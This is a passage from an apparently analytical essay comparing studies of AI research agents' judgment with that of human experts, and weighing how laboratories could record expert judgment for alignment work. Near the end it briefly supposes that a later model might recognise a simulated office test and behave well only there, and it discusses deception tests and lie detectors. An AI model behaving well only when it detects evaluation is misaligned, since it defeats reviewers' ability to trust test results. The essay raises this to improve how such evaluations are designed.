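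At the current rate of growth, models would make up for a halved multiplier in about three months. This seriously challenges the expectation that missing scores will keep agents dependent on people. But these tasks still had a hidden score, and agents could approximate it by building their own test sets, which they did in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. An agent working on the deception test could also build a test set, but it would probably fill it with planted lies, which are the cases the reviewer already distrusts.

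The tasks also required little invention. A model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined known methods. The benchmark therefore shows that the best model can search efficiently among known methods once somebody has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure how well a model picks problems.

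### Choosing what to investigate

Kanke gave agents more freedom. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments per paper and ranked them by how much each deserved to be pursued. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new.

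An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did nearly as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they had written them. They also favoured experiments that were likely to come out as they had predicted, which is a problem because the field needs to find out where its methods fail.

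All of these labels come from models, and no human researchers ranked the same experiments for comparison. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of how they ranked it. An agent might think harder about its ranking if it determined which experiments ran.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared agents with whole research communities. They gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and checked how closely these resembled the papers that people published in 2026. A model reduced each document to five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Zhong and colleagues then calculated what share of the human papers' parts also appeared in similar proposals, giving each part a weight of

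$$w = -\log_2 p$$

where *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. In machine learning systems, 43% of papers share a motivation with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so a matching approach counts almost four times as much.

Human papers score between 10% and 14% against one another on this measure, depending on the field, and the agents reached about 18% of that human level. The agents came closer on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans, although human papers also agree more on problems. For example, one human paper and one agent proposal both addressed the overhead of moving parts of a model in and out of memory. The paper retrained the component that selects those parts, while the proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which parts the model would use.

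A low match does not by itself mean poor judgment. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The ratings are better evidence. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them proposals and half papers, without being told which were which. They rated the papers' chance of success at 71 out of 100 and the proposals' at 50. However, they guessed that a model had written the proposals in 86% of reviews, so the comparison was not very blind. The papers had also all been finished and published, which excludes many of the community's failed ideas.

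*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested models on a decision closer to those a research lead makes. Eight models were given a project's goal and its results so far, and chose between two next steps. One step was recommended in the project's own paper, and the other came from a similar paper. One project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. Its paper recommended giving the agents tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, and the alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

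Each model saw all 80 pairs in both orders. Models chose the authors' direction both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers. They chose the other direction both times on 15.0% to 36.2%. In a pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61% of their answers, but they saw each pair in only one order, so this figure is not comparable with the models' results. The authors' direction may also be the worse of the two. Researchers list future work for many reasons, and the biomedical example shows how reasonable the alternative can be.

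### How one model can do well and badly

| Study | What the agent decides | What it is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next experiment on a fixed problem, with scores along the way | Processor time an expert needs | 2.3 times as efficient, for the best model |
| Kanke | Which of its own five experiments matters most | Three models' ranking after all five have run | 38% agreement on the top choice, with 20% by chance |
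| Zhong and colleagues | What to propose, given the literature up to 2025 | Papers people published in 2026 | 18% of the human level |
| Trehan and Chopra | The next direction for a project | The authors' recommendation | 45.0–67.5% agreement, with 25% by chance |

Some of the differences come from the models tested. Zhong and colleagues did not test any of the models that lead TasteVal. Opus 4.5, one of the models that Trehan and Chopra tested, needed about seven times as much processor time as the experts on four of TasteVal's tasks. A newer model might do much better at choosing directions.

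But Kanke did test Opus 5.5, along with other leading models, and found no clear benefit from the agents' rankings. The main difference from TasteVal is feedback. Suppose one in five of an agent's ideas is good. If every experiment reveals whether the idea was good, the agent will find a good one in five tries on average. If it has to commit to one idea before seeing any results, it will be wrong four times out of five. An agent can therefore experiment efficiently and still be bad at choosing which problem is worth the experiments.

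Alignment researchers face both situations. If someone has defined a measure of how strongly jurors' errors are correlated, an agent may soon search for better juries more efficiently than any expert. Deciding whether debate deserves another six months of research is more like the choice in Trehan and Chopra's study, except that the outcome may take years to appear.

The best objection to recording human judgment is that agents' own judgment will catch up before a record is of much use. Hobbhahn expects better models to make almost all such preparation obsolete. But laboratories already have plentiful agent labour, so a record could help until agents catch up, even if that happens soon. Laboratories would also need some record of experts' decisions to tell when agents had caught up. They can use automatic scores for some tasks, but for a choice between two research directions they have little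 besides experts' decisions to compare agents' choices with.

### Expert ratings before and after execution

Even if agents lack good judgment, experts may lack it too. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' opinions of ideas before and after the ideas were carried out.

The ideas came from their earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* In that study, 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Reviewers who did not know the source rated the agent's ideas more novel than the researchers'.

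For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper. Four or five new reviewers rated each paper without knowing where the idea had come from. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
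| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished slightly behind, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers had changed some experimental details, such as using a model's ratings instead of an expensive study with native speakers. These changes removed a human evaluation from six of the model's ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the main result.

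The early ratings also said little about which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after execution was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. Si and colleagues had only 19 human ideas and 24 from the model, so the true correlations could be moderately positive. Noise in the ratings also pulls a correlation towards zero. If $R_b$ and $R_a$ are the shares of the variation in ratings before and after execution that reflect real differences between ideas, then

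$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_b R_a}$$

If these shares were 0.3 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.21. Averaging more reviewers' scores would therefore help, but it would not correct an error they all made, such as wrongly assuming that a proposed method would work.

A laboratory that records experts' preferences between untested proposals risks recording what makes a proposal attractive rather than what makes it work. A judge trained on the early ratings would have wrongly learned to prefer the model's ideas. Each record should therefore include the result the expert expects and what would change the verdict, and someone should add the outcome after the experiment. Several reviewers had already written conditional verdicts, saying that an idea would be exciting if the experiments showed a clear improvement, a condition that a score out of 10 would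 omit.

These findings also weaken the evidence from Zhong and colleagues, whose reviewers rated the proposals' chances of success without seeing any of them carried out. The reviewers may well be right, since the model's ideas fared worse than expected in the earlier experiment, but similar judgments made from reading alone proved unreliable in that experiment.

For tasks with an automatic score, past results appear to predict which method will score higher better than experts do. Wen and colleagues trained a model on past results, and it picked the better of two methods more often than specialists did. Mule and colleagues collected their training pairs from 724 public leaderboards, without needing experts to annotate them.

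Experts still seem better than agents at deciding what a score means. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A laboratory could record the researchers' habit in one sentence and check whether agents follow it.

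Alignment research differs because carrying out an idea may not show whether it was good. Testing a prompting method shows whether it improves answers, but with the deception test, reviewers still have to decide what a high score means. Their later verdict may be no more reliable than their first, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts are systematically wrong on some of these questions. A record of experts' judgment would still help if they judge better than the agents, but nobody has measured whether they do. This is a reason to record experts' reasons, which other people can dispute, and not just their verdicts.

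### Advice that goes out of date

Research plans age quickly. The 43 plans in the follow-up by Si and colleagues were no more than about a year old, but the researchers made 22 changes to the models the plans called for and 29 changes to the datasets. One plan named GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researcher used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 instead.

These changes did little damage because the researchers knew they could alter a plan's experimental details but not its proposed method. They also had to list every change for approval. A direction document could divide its contents in the same way. Agents could update the named models and datasets themselves, but would have to ask before changing the question or the standard of evidence.

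Advice about what agents can do goes out of date even faster. On four of TasteVal's tasks, Opus 4.5 needed about seven times as much processor time as the experts. Less than a year later, Opus 5.5 needed under half the experts' time, though on a slightly different set of tasks. Advice to leave experimental design to people would have been reasonable for Opus 4.5 but wasteful for Opus 5.5. If agents' efficiency relative to experts keeps doubling every three months, it will grow 16-fold in a year, so any advice that depends on it needs to include a date and name the model it applies to.

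Accounts of past events stay valid longer. If a jury of identical models made correlated mistakes, that will remain true even if a new model makes the problem easy to solve. Arguments about evidence also last. If a lie detector has been tested only on lies that models were asked to tell, the results cannot show that it detects other lies, whichever model it examines. A record of such events and arguments should remain valid for several generations of models, though a laboratory would still have to review what follows from them.

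More capable models can also undermine a standard that once worked. Suppose a reviewer accepts a model's behaviour in a simulated office as evidence of how it behaves at work. That may be sensible if the model can't tell the simulation from real work. A later model might recognise the simulation and behave well only there, so the reviewer should record the standard along with the assumption that the model can't tell the difference.

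In fields with quick feedback, bad scores soon show that advice is out of date. An agent told to use an outdated training method, for example, will see that other methods score better. But an outdated standard for the deception test could keep producing reassuring results. Alignment records therefore need scheduled reviews by people who know the latest failures, and estimates of the work involved in recording should include the time these reviews take.

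### Agents that share a few people's views

If every agent reads the same document, one person's blind spot becomes a blind spot of the whole programme. Suppose ten teams of agents each work on a direction that has a 10% chance of success, and the directions succeed or fail independently. With *n* different directions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which is 65% for ten directions. The table compares this with some other invented cases.

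| How ten teams choose | Different directions | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| From one expert's first choice | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Unguided, but with similar ideas | 3 | 10% | 27% |
| From five experts' different choices | 5 | 20% | 67% |

An expert whose choices are twice as good can still make the programme worse by directing every agent to the same work. But unguided agents don't choose independently either, which weakens this argument against recording expert judgment. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas on each topic were not near-duplicates, although its instructions listed the earlier titles and asked it not to repeat them. That was a 2024 model, but Kanke found something similar in October 2026. For one paper, four leading models all wrote the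 same experiment first, both alone and in teams.

Using models from several companies may not solve this. Trehan and Chopra found that on 24 of 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction. The models often preferred to scale up a method or apply it more widely. Records of researchers' judgment could supply some of the variety that such models lack.

How a laboratory gives agents the guidance also matters. Zhong and colleagues counted the different research tasks that a population of agents took up in the field of automated research, using as many agent proposals as there were human papers.

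| What each agent received | Different tasks |
|---|---|
| Only a description of the field | 36 |
| A map of the field's common tasks and methods | 39 |
| Its own assigned topic | 125 |
| Its own topic and access to other agents' earlier proposals | 192 |
| Human papers, for comparison | 200 |

Assigning topics to the agents widened their range of tasks, while giving them a map of the whole field barely did. A laboratory could therefore give different agents different researchers' priorities, and give some agents none. A wider range doesn't guarantee good ideas, since the agents with the widest range of tasks matched hardly any more of the human papers' ideas than those given only a description of the field.

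Variety of judgment is especially valuable in alignment because a research programme may not discover for years that a shared assumption was wrong. A judge trained on TASTE's labels, for example, would mostly spread the opinions of two researchers. A laboratory should ask researchers with rival approaches to write separate records, and should not merge them into a compromise.

### Asking experts at the time

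Instead of using a written record, agents could ask an expert whenever they face a difficult choice. The expert can look at the actual result, ask what the agent has already tried, and use knowledge too recent to be in a record. No published experiment appears to compare the two approaches in research agents, so the case for either rests mostly on the resources it requires.

Suppose recording takes *H* hours now. Later, agents face *N* decisions, the record settles a share *q* of them, and each one would otherwise have taken an expert *t* hours. If an hour of the expert's time will be worth *k* times as much then as it is now, recording saves more than it costs when

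$$H < k\,q\,N\,t$$

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each idea. If experts take as long to answer an agent live, a record that takes 40 hours to write and settles half of the decisions saves as much time as it took to write after 150 decisions. If expert time becomes five times as valuable after the record is written, because each expert directs many more agents, the value of the time saved matches that of the time spent writing after 30 decisions. Maintenance raises these numbers, since experts have to do it later, when their time is more valuable.

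Thousands of agents could face 150 small decisions in a day, but the question of whether to abandon a whole research direction comes up far less often. If a laboratory makes four such decisions a year and an expert spends three hours on each, asking the expert live takes 12 hours. A record that takes 40 hours to write and settles half of these decisions would save only six hours in that year, so it would not be worth writing for that year alone unless expert time became nearly seven times as valuable. Agents should therefore often bring the most important decisions to a person, with the history of earlier attempts already written down to keep the conversation short.

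A laboratory could also skip the advance work and save experts' answers to agents' questions as they accumulate. Each answer would come with a real case, and experts would not spend time on questions that nobody asks. This is probably the best way to extend a record, but a poor way to start one. An agent has to recognise that a choice is difficult before it asks, and an agent that ranks experiments in the order it thought of them may not notice that it is making a choice. The first wave of questions would also arrive when the experts are busiest. A short initial record could help agents recognise when to stop and ask.

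Some questions cost less to answer by running an experiment than by getting an expert's judgment. In Kanke's study, proposing and running an experiment cost about $3 when a single agent did the proposing. Reviewers in the 2024 study of ideas received $25 per review. At these prices, an agent with five small ideas should test all five instead of asking an expert which is best. The same holds for small alignment experiments with an automatic score, but not for a trial on a production-scale model, which may use more compute than thousands of small experiments. A low running cost also doesn't help much with a test of deception, because somebody still has to work out what the result means.
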